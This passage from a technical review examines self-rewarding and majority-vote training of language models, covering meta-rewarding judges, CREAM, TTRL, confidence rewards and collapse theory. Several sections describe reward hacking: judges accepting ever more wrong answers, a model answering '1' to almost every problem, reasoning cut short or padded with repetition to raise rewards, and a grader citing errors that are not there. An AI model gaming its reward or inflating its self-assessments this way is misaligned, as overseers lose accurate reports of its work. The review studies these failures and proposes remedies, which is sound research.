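The win rate did not improve on mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. This fits the standard objective, which shifts probability among answers the model could already write. The small rise on MT-Bench came with a fall on GSM8K. Scores on four of the five standard benchmarks in the paper's main comparison fell in both rounds, and the fifth stayed flat. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained, which is fair for most of the individual drops, but the decline is consistent.

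Most of the judge's improvement came from human rankings rather than self-rewarding. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% without the human-ranked judging examples, 78.7% with them, and 81.7% after self-rewarding. The last three points amount to about 15 pairs in a test set of roughly 500. These pairs also came from Open Assistant, whereas the loop needs a judge that can rank the model's own answers.

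### What came from outside the loop

The model learned both of its roles from human data before the loop began. The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a fixed model that Meta had aligned with more than a million annotations. Yuan and colleagues report that the model in training can also write the prompts, but their main results don't rely on this.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 to help decide when to stop each round of training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous one. This check could have ended a round before training on the self-assigned reward made the model worse, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the model's own scores also determined when to stop.

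### How errors build up when the judge changes

A fixed reward model has faults, but they don't change during training. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes and judges the answers, so training on its judgments changes both the writer and the judge. If the judge slightly favours long answers, training makes long answers more likely. In the next round, all four candidates tend to be longer, and the longest again has an advantage. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, average length grew by 42% in the first round and by 64% in the second.

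Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that if the judge changes between rounds, its scores are no longer on one scale, so they can rise just because the judge has become more lenient.

As self-rewarding training continues, the chosen and rejected answers in each pair become more alike. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score both answers. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold. They argue on theoretical grounds that direct preference optimization (DPO) updates get smaller as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge, because DPO learns from the difference between them.

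A smaller gap also makes the labels less reliable. Suppose a judge's scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of half a point. With three judgements per answer, the judge orders two answers correctly about 99% of the time if their true scores differ by 0.9 points, but only 60% of the time if they differ by 0.1. Later rounds therefore learn from noisier preferences as the gap shrinks, though a shrinking gap isn't in itself a sign of failure, since better answers could also bring scores closer together.

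### Training the judge as well

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, noted that the original loop trains the model to write answers but does not directly train it to judge them. They added a meta-judge, which is the same model prompted to pick the more accurate of two judgements of an answer. The model judges each answer 11 times, and the meta-judge compares the judgements of whichever answer has the most varied scores. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair. They then trained the model with DPO on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.

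Wu and colleagues also limited length. Instead of always choosing the top-scoring answer, they chose the shortest answer with a score close to the top, and rejected the longest one with a score close to the bottom. They applied the same rule to ordinary self-rewarding for comparison. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had a win rate of 22.9%, the two methods gave these win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length:

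| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Length control kept answers to an average of about 2,000 characters in the last round of both methods, little more than at the start. The benefit of the meta-judge is less certain. The method that used it led by less than one point in the third round and by four points in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the final scores of 29.1% and 27.3% have overlapping margins of error.

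It is also unclear how much the judging improved. On 170 pairs of answers from the starting model, the judge agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% after four rounds of Meta-Rewarding, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary self-rewarding ended at 53.0%. In a second test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and its score was how often GPT-4 agreed with the order. Both methods improved and ended with almost the same score, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

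The meta-judge soon developed a bias of its own, towards judgements with higher scores. When two judgements had different scores, it initially preferred the higher one 63% of the time, and after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. Training on these preferences teaches the judge little except to give higher scores. The average score for answers from the unchanged starting model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, an increase that came entirely from the judge. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and report that the meta-judge's preference for whichever judgement came first hindered further improvement in the third.

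### Discounting doubtful preferences

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, argue that the loop treats too many of its preferences as certain. Two answers can be equally good, but the judge still has to name a winner, and DPO then trains the model to tell them apart. CREAM has the previous round's model rank the same answers and measures how far the two rankings agree. If C is this consistency, from 0 to 1, the training loss becomes

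loss = C · DPO(chosen over rejected) + (1 − C) · DPO(rejected over chosen)

With C = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With C = 0.8, training pushes the model toward preferring the chosen answer with 80% probability, and with C = 0.5, toward no preference.

Small models are poor at written judgements, so CREAM ranks answers by the reward implied by DPO, which depends on how much more probable an answer has become relative to the reference model. Two rounds of plain self-rewarding lowered a Llama 3 model's GSM8K score from 78.4% to 77.5%, while CREAM raised it from 78.4% to 81.7%.

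However, CREAM filters out only judgements that change between rounds, so it misses errors that persist. Consecutive models share most of what they have learned. If both prefer long answers, or both accept the sensor program that returns zero, their rankings will agree and CREAM will give the mistaken preference full weight.

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared a model's written judgements with the reward implied by DPO in the same model. Over three rounds with Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as expected by chance.

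The disagreement was just as common on pairs that the model had already trained on. DPO should have made the implied reward agree with the labels on those pairs. This suggests that the model's new written judgements contradicted about half of its old ones, and that either the old labels or the new judgements were poor.

Zhou and colleagues train the two judges to agree and use only the pairs on which they do. They report a 14% improvement in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. But training the judges to agree makes their agreement weaker evidence that a preference is right, because they can learn to make the same mistake.

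### Keeping the paired answers apart

Temporal Self-Rewarding addresses the shrinking gap between chosen and rejected answers by taking them from different versions of the model. The rejected answer usually comes from the original model, from before the loop, whose worst answer tends to score lower than the current model's. Running DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If the future model writes an answer that scores higher than the current best, that answer replaces it as the chosen one. A second DPO run then trains the current model on the improved pairs.

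Each round therefore needs two training runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method had a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. After correction for length, the rates were 27.9% and 19.9%. The old rejected answers accounted for nearly all of the gain, since a version without the future model reached 29.06% after four rounds.

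The benefit in length-corrected win rate was 12.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 3.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and almost nothing for Llama 3.2 3B. These figures are all somewhat optimistic because *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports each method's best round, chosen by the test results. The loop also had outside help from GPT-4o, which filtered the examples that taught the model to judge.

None of these changes shows where an answer goes wrong, which matters most in mathematics. A single score for a ten-step solution gives every step the same label, even if only the seventh is faulty. Process-based Self-Rewarding, a method from 2025, has the model write several candidates for the next step and judge them against each other, so that DPO can train on single steps. This makes the feedback more precise but doesn't remove errors that the writer and the judge share.

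### A theory of growing confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why such loops improve instead of collapsing. Their model replaces the written judgement with a much simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives an answer:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

The reference model is the one from the previous round. If each update reaches the exact solution of the standard objective, the next policy is

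π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x)^{1 + 1/β} / Z(x)

Each round of training raises the model's probability for each answer to a power greater than one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Likely answers gain probability and unlikely ones lose it, which is called sharpening.

The central quantity in the theory is the policy condition number

κ_t = E[ 1 / π_t(y*_t | x) ]

where y*_t is the answer that the model finds most likely and E is the average over prompts. A model that always gives its favourite answer a probability of 80% has a condition number of 1.25. If the probability is 1%, the condition number is 100.

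Fu and colleagues first prove a limit on what a single round can do. They call it a failure on a prompt if the trained model still gives its favourite answer a probability of at most one half. With n training pairs and a set Π of possible models, there are hard cases in which any self-rewarding method fails on a share of prompts of at least the order of

√( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

This limit is severe for long answers. If the most likely token always has a probability of 90%, a 100-token answer made of those tokens has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so κ₀ is about 38,000. By comparison, Yuan and colleagues had 3,964 pairs in their first round.

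For T rounds, the theory gives an upper limit. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is, apart from constants and logarithms, no more than

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^{(T−1)/2} ]

Here n is the number of pairs per round, c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely answers. The limit is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling n halves it if the other quantities stay the same. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model first overcomes a poor start by becoming consistent with itself, and then learns at the usual statistical rate.

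The starting model matters more than this conclusion suggests. The definition of c includes round zero, so the starting model's favourite answer has a probability of at least c on every prompt. κ₀ is therefore at most 1/c, and the term that fades is never larger than the 1/√c that remains. If the starting model gives its favourite answers a probability of 1%, the bracket can begin at 20 but never fall below 10. More rounds can at most halve the limit, so it stays high for a very uncertain starting model however long the loop runs.

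### Confident and wrong

The theorem also concerns the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. In the earlier two-program example, the model writes the faulty sensor program 80% of the time. With the log-probability reward and β = 1, this share rises to 94% after one round and 99.6% after two. The condition number falls from 1.25 to 1.06 and then to 1.004, so the loop is succeeding by the theory's measure. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external true preference.

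Much of the theory may not apply to the method that Yuan and colleagues used. In the theory, the reward is an answer's log-probability, but a model that writes a judgement can give its highest score to an answer it would rarely write. Each additional token also lowers an answer's probability, so a log-probability reward tends to favour short answers, while Yuan and colleagues' loop produced longer and longer ones. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all answers have the same length. Their reward is closer to those used in methods that train a model on its own confidence.

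They also see support for the theory in experiments where performance rises quickly and then levels off. The win rate that Yuan and colleagues report doesn't show this pattern, since it rose by 5.4 points in the first round of the loop and 5.1 in the second.

### More accepted answers, the same accuracy

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which Chen and colleagues cite, shows a real loop drifting away from the truth. Zhou trained Qwen3 4B on GSM8K for two rounds. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged each one without a reference answer, and DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou used a program to compare the final answers with the correct ones, but did not use the results in judging or training.

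On the full test, the judge accepted 71.6% of answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, while accuracy fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, so by the end its verdicts were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The new wrong answers were shorter on average, with a clean structure but faulty arithmetic.

In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead of using the judge's reward. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy barely changed, so the judge's reward probably caused the drift, rather than DPO itself.

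The model's accuracy was only 20% because Zhou made it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off. Zhou chose this setup deliberately, because a judge can overstate accuracy only by marking wrong answers as right. The overstatement can reach 80 points if 20% of answers are right, but at most 16 if 84% are right. When the model could reason and started at 84%, the observed gap was 8.6 points in a single run. The large effect therefore applies to tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are the ones people would most want a model to improve on.

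The failure also doesn't occur in every training run. With Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, the gap widened from 41 points to between 56 and 63 in three of five runs. The other two showed no inflation.

Other judges accepted many of the same errors. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three agreed let through 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, averaged over three runs. When Zhou used this panel as the reward, accuracy didn't improve, and a larger Qwen model not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. Chen and colleagues take Zhou's result as a warning that a judge from a different model family may still share the bias it is supposed to detect.

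The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to answer the question itself first. On a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if in doubt. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. The judge evidently could solve these problems, but the proposed answer had swayed its verdict under the first prompt.

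Zhou then trained the model with a stricter judge, which solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer and accepted the candidate only if it exactly matched the judge's own answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds. This prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

This remedy needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that a program can compare. On programming problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters overestimated its programs slightly more when it committed to a solution first, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. Essays don't meet the second requirement, because they have no exact answer to match.

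### Judges tied to outside evidence

Replacing the self-judge with another model doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it helps only if the other model judges quality better. In the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments, training with an external judge of 13 billion parameters produced clearly better models than self-judging, while a judge of 6 billion did about as well as self-judging. Wu and colleagues tried a reward model with 34 billion parameters and got a win rate of 24.6% after one round, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. They suspect that the reward model favoured long answers.

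DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary language, so a program can't check them by comparing a final number with a known answer. DeepSeek had mathematicians grade a sample of proofs as wrong, partly right or right, then rewarded a grading model for matching their grades. The grading model could still earn this reward by giving a faulty proof the correct low grade but citing errors that weren't there, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the cited errors were real.

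The proof writer must then grade its own work. Most of its reward depends on the proof, but about a quarter depends on whether its self-assessment matches the trained grader's, so it gets more reward for admitting a gap than for declaring a faulty proof complete. In later rounds, repeated automatic checks replaced expert labelling. The finished model used a great deal of computation per problem to score 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics competition. That score doesn't show how much the self-grading contributed.

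The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, on open-ended requests by having it compare pairs of its own answers against written criteria. These comparisons supplied the reward. Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks with checkable results, such as programs that pass or fail their tests. The judge therefore changed along with the model's answers, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, but outside results kept correcting it.

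The method assumes that skill at judging checkable work carries over to work that nobody can check. This is plausible for habits such as reading an answer closely before scoring it, but less so for matters of taste, because a test that exposes a faulty program provides no information about whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

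## Training a model on its own majority answer or confidence

A model can also reward itself without writing any judgement. When a question has a short final answer, a program can count the model's answers and reward the most common one. Majority voting did better than Self-Refine at equal token use. Since 2025, researchers have used the vote to train models as well as to choose answers.

### Rewarding the most common answer

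Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test without using the correct answers. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct.
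3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the weights using 32 of the solutions. The next time the question comes up, the updated model votes again.

Training usually uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each solution's reward with the average for the same question. Solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. If all solutions agree, they have the same reward and the question adds nothing to the update.

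Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer from 65 independent solutions is then right about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 95% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors. The majority answer in a sample may differ from the model's most likely answer, or that most likely answer may be wrong. More votes reduce only the first error. Without outside information, it is generally impossible to tell which questions have the second. Their own method updates the model more cautiously when the vote is divided, but this doesn't help when a large majority agrees on a wrong answer.

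Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each test. These are some of their results, as the percentage of single answers that were right before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
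| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from solving about four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems to about twelve. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the same model started barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Its votes contained little information, and its score fell slightly.

Some of these gains may have little to do with the vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The Llama model also gained less than the Qwen2.5 models on both mathematics tests.

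Wilson and colleagues also point out that the majority answer among 64 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. A loop that only strengthened the existing majority on each problem could not have exceeded 66.4%.

### Rewarding confidence

Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers match. Other methods reward the model for being certain, which needs nothing but its own probabilities. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared voting with four such rewards. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program normally checks answers against known ones.)

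| Reward | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average divergence between the next-token probabilities and a distribution that makes all tokens equally likely |
| Token-level entropy | average entropy of the next-token probabilities, with a minus sign |
| Trajectory-level entropy | average log-probability of the tokens in the answer |
| Probability | product of the probabilities of those tokens |

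Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Two tokens with probabilities of 50% each have an entropy of 0.69. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, and it reaches zero when one token is certain. All four rewards therefore rise as the model becomes more confident in what it writes, whether or not it is right. The log-probability reward in Fu and colleagues' theory also rises with confidence.

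### How agreement feeds on itself

He and colleagues derive the effect of the voting reward from the standard objective. Let p be the total probability of all solutions that end in the majority answer. They have a reward of 1 and all others have 0, so the exact solution multiplies their probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling:

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives a simpler form:

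p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. A majority of 60% has odds of 1.5, which grow to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1 over three steps, so its share rises to 80%, 92% and 97%. This happens whether or not the majority answer is correct. If it is wrong and the right answer starts with 30%, the right answer's share falls to 15%, 6% and 2% over the same steps.

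This process, called sharpening, continues from step to step because the derivation always uses the current model as the reference model, as in Song and colleagues' formulation of repeated self-improvement.

He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 geometrically, assuming that the majority answer never changes, which is more plausible with many votes, and that its probability rises at every step. These assumptions don't guarantee convergence to 1, since a probability can rise at every step and still level off at, say, 0.7. The stated rate also applies only when each round takes the model all the way to the optimum. In practice each round makes a single gradient update, which moves the model only part of the way, so the probability should rise more slowly in real training.

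### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with votes and once with the true answers. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained on votes at first matched or outperformed the one trained on true answers. As training continued, its reward kept rising but its accuracy fell.

The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of solutions for each of the five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable settings for a longer run, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

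The five rewards led to three kinds of failure:

- With voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined gradually.
- With the probability reward, answers became too short. If every token has a probability of 95%, ten tokens have a joint probability of 60% and a hundred tokens 0.6%, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out reasoning.
- With the two entropy rewards, the model began to repeat itself. After a phrase has appeared several times, its next repetition is easy to predict, and each predictable token improves the average.

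*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme failure of voting with the same small model. By the last 50 steps, the model answered "1" to almost every problem. The reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. About 2.4% of the problems have the answer 1, which explains the remaining accuracy. The paper's remedy is to block the training signal on the tokens of the final answer, so that the reward can't directly make any particular answer more likely.

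He et al. call collapse inevitable once training goes beyond what the model knows, but the timing varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. In a Qwen model of the same size fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 output, the rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout the run.

They turned this variation into a measure of the starting model, the Model Collapse Step. It is the step at which reward accuracy, the share of solutions whose voted reward matches their true reward, drops below 1%. At that point almost every solution earns a reward for a wrong answer. In the quickest setting, seven models reached it after 14 to 195 steps. Models that took longer to collapse generally gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Measuring the collapse used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training.

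A laboratory could use this measure to choose a base model, though seven models are a small sample. According to He and colleagues, the measure also needs no true answers, but this seems to conflict with its definition, because reward accuracy compares the voted rewards with the true ones.

### Right answers that lose the vote

Average accuracy doesn't show what happens on individual problems. He and colleagues picked 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained a fresh copy of the model on each one, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. After 100 passes, the model's most likely answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just grew more certain of its initial answer.

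Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through ordinary TTRL, in which the model trained on all of a test's problems together. Across the models and tests they counted, 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% were solvable at the start but lost accuracy. The losses were concentrated in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. On MATH-500, it got worse on 53.8% of problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

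Lin and colleagues describe the degraded problems as corrupted from right to wrong, but that can't be true of all of them. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it had solved every problem outside the degraded group and none inside it, it would have scored only 46.2%. Unless the final accuracy and the size of the degraded group were measured at different points in training, Llama must still have produced some right answers to many of the degraded problems.

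Still, some right answers disappeared during training. Among the Llama problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win the vote, the extinction window. They track it with the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. Llama's solutions were right 41.1% of the time while answers were still changing often, and 3.3% of the time once the changes stopped.

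Calculating the flip rate doesn't require true answers, so a fall in the rate could serve as a warning. But it also falls when the model settles on a right answer. Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, lowers the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates on once-disputed problems where one answer now dominates. Across four mathematics tests, its average accuracy was 29.2% with Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 24.1% for plain TTRL, and 59.7% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 57.6%. An earlier method, SCOPE, did about as well on both models.

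These results contradict the sharpening theorem's assumption that the majority answer never changes. Under that assumption, an answer that wins the first vote should only become more likely with training, yet many correct answers won early votes and later lost. Chance can change the result of a close vote, and so can training on other problems, because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

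### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

He et al. tested how the number of training problems affects stability by training the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

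Training on a small set of problems helped even when the majority answers were wrong. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answers were still all wrong, yet the model had improved on two other sets of problems. The researchers suggest that training on a small set makes the model memorise isolated answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. This is supported by the KL divergence from the starting model, which was only 0.057 for the model trained on 32 problems, about half that of the model trained on 512. However, their explanation accounts better for the lack of harm than for the improvement.

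Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation for the effect of size. In Ding's model, N problems each have two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

Each problem has its own number u_i, while all problems share v. In a language model, v could be a preference for a particular number or format. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each answer.

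At the start, half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, all with the same confidence a. With three votes per problem, an answer with probability p gains log-odds at an average speed proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This speed is zero at p = 50%, where the votes are equally likely to go either way. It peaks at 0.096 when p is about 79%, then falls as fewer of the model's answers differ from the majority.

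Suppose chance shifts v slightly towards +. The model becomes more confident on problems where it leans towards + and less confident on those where it leans towards −. Below 79% confidence, sharpening speeds up as confidence rises, so the + problems move v more than the − problems, and the shift grows. Above 79%, sharpening slows as confidence rises, and the shift shrinks. Collapse therefore depends on how far the shift grows before the model's confidence on the problems passes 79%.

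The number of problems matters because each one has only a 1/N share of the training. Its confidence grows at a rate proportional to F(a)/N. The shared push w collects the pull of every problem, so it grows at a rate proportional to λ²F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F, and N does not appear. Dividing the second rate by the first removes time from the calculation. Adding up the growth until the problems reach 79% gives

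total growth in log w = λ² · N · G, where G = ln( 0.096 / F(a) )

With more problems, each one stays undecided for longer, and the push has more time to grow. In simulations, Ding found that collapse becomes likely when this total reaches about 2.6, which means that the push has grown about 13-fold. The critical number of problems is therefore

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² · G)

At an initial confidence of a = 0.5 in log-odds, or a probability of 62%, F is 0.0576 and G is 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number of problems is 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 506. Doubling the coupling to 0.2 divides this number by four, to about 126. In simulations with a coupling of 0.1, the transition came at 536 problems. The risk of collapse rose gradually, from almost none to near certainty as the number of problems grew three- or fourfold.

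The critical number of 506 falls between the 128 problems with which He and colleagues saw stable training and the 512 with which they saw reward hacking. This match is not evidence for the theory, because nobody has measured the coupling in a language model, and the other values Ding simulated gave critical numbers from 60 to 5,750.

The theory's better support comes from an experiment with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Ding trained it to decide whether three digits add up to more than three others. In one version, the network's design cancelled any shared push, meaning a push towards the same answer on every input, and none of the 168 training runs collapsed. When Ding put a strong shared push back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared push can cause collapse.

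Predicting collapse in advance worked less well, with forecasts based on the untrained network right in 71% of cases, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. According to the theory, one network should have been almost completely safe, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried rewarding the network for giving + and − equally often overall. This stopped it from giving the same answer to every input, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned an arbitrary rule that split the inputs evenly.

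### When wrong votes still push the right way

A shared direction can also explain why training on wrong votes often works. Wilson and colleagues argue that the effect of training depends on the sum of the updates from all questions in a batch, since one question has little influence even on its own answer. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

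If the errors in the updates from different questions point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, so the useful part of the updates can outgrow them in a large batch. The sum of unrelated errors of equal size grows with the square root of their number, so 256 of them add up to only about 16 times one error. The useful parts add up to 256 times one of them if they all point the same way.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the update from voted rewards with the update from true rewards in five models. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for the random choice of questions, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, in every model. They also corrupted the true rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on purpose:

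| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong (%) | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| True rewards, flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| True rewards, flipped by answer length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| True rewards, flipped by answer length | 31.4 | −0.13 |

(The 1.01 is an estimate with sampling error.) At the same error rate, random mistakes left the direction intact, while mistakes that followed a common rule nearly destroyed it. In a training batch for the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of the questions analysed, but the update from the whole batch still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76. This could explain how TTRL improved the majority vote, since the model can get better at a problem with a wrong majority through what it learns on the others.

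However, the comparison leaves out questions on which all of a model's solutions were wrong. True rewards give no update direction for these questions, but majority voting still rewards a wrong answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 92 of the 256 questions in a batch dropped out because its solutions were all right or all wrong. The true and voted updates may therefore differ more over a whole batch than the cosine suggests.

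Training on true answers still worked better than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was right on 84.5% of MATH-500 problems with true-answer rewards and 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, up from 74.7% before training. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors from one step to the next over nine steps and found that they added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

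These runs were far shorter than the 1,000 steps after which He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed. Wilson's and Ding's results are compatible if errors start out unrelated and later develop a common direction, as they clearly had by the time a model answered "1" to everything. Neither study tracked a language model's errors through a collapse, so this explanation is untested.

### Removing wrong votes or buying true answers

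If wrong votes cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority answers and found the usual rise and fall in performance. When they left out every problem whose majority answer was wrong, training remained stable. This supports the explanation but isn't a practical remedy, because identifying the wrong votes requires the true answers.

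They then tested how much a few true answers would help. Their method, CARE, can look up the answers to up to 20% of the problems during training. A small classifier estimates whether a vote is right from signs such as the split of the votes, the length of the solutions and the model's internal activity. Problems with votes judged trustworthy keep their pseudo-labels. For the rest, another classifier estimates how much the true answer would change the training signal. CARE looks up the answers expected to change it most and drops the remaining problems.

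Rewarding solutions that match the true answer instead of the majority answer helps most when a sizeable minority of the solutions are right. If five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer and the other three are right, using the true answer reverses every reward. If all eight are wrong, using the true answer gives them all the same reward, which removes a harmful signal but gives the model nothing to learn from.

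The table shows the average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only (TTRL) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with 20% true answers chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with 20% true answers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Adding true answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because the wrong votes on the other problems remained. Training only on that fifth, without any votes, worked better than also training on the votes for the rest. So most of the benefit of CARE may come from identifying which votes to ignore. Its classifiers learn this from true answers, so the method still relies on external feedback, though only a small amount.

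Tools can also supply outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and checks answers with tools so that it can overrule a wrong majority.

He et al. got a better result without true answers on Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. The model wrote solutions and then judged in writing whether they were right, as in self-rewarding training. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. The loop clearly beat training on trajectory-level entropy.

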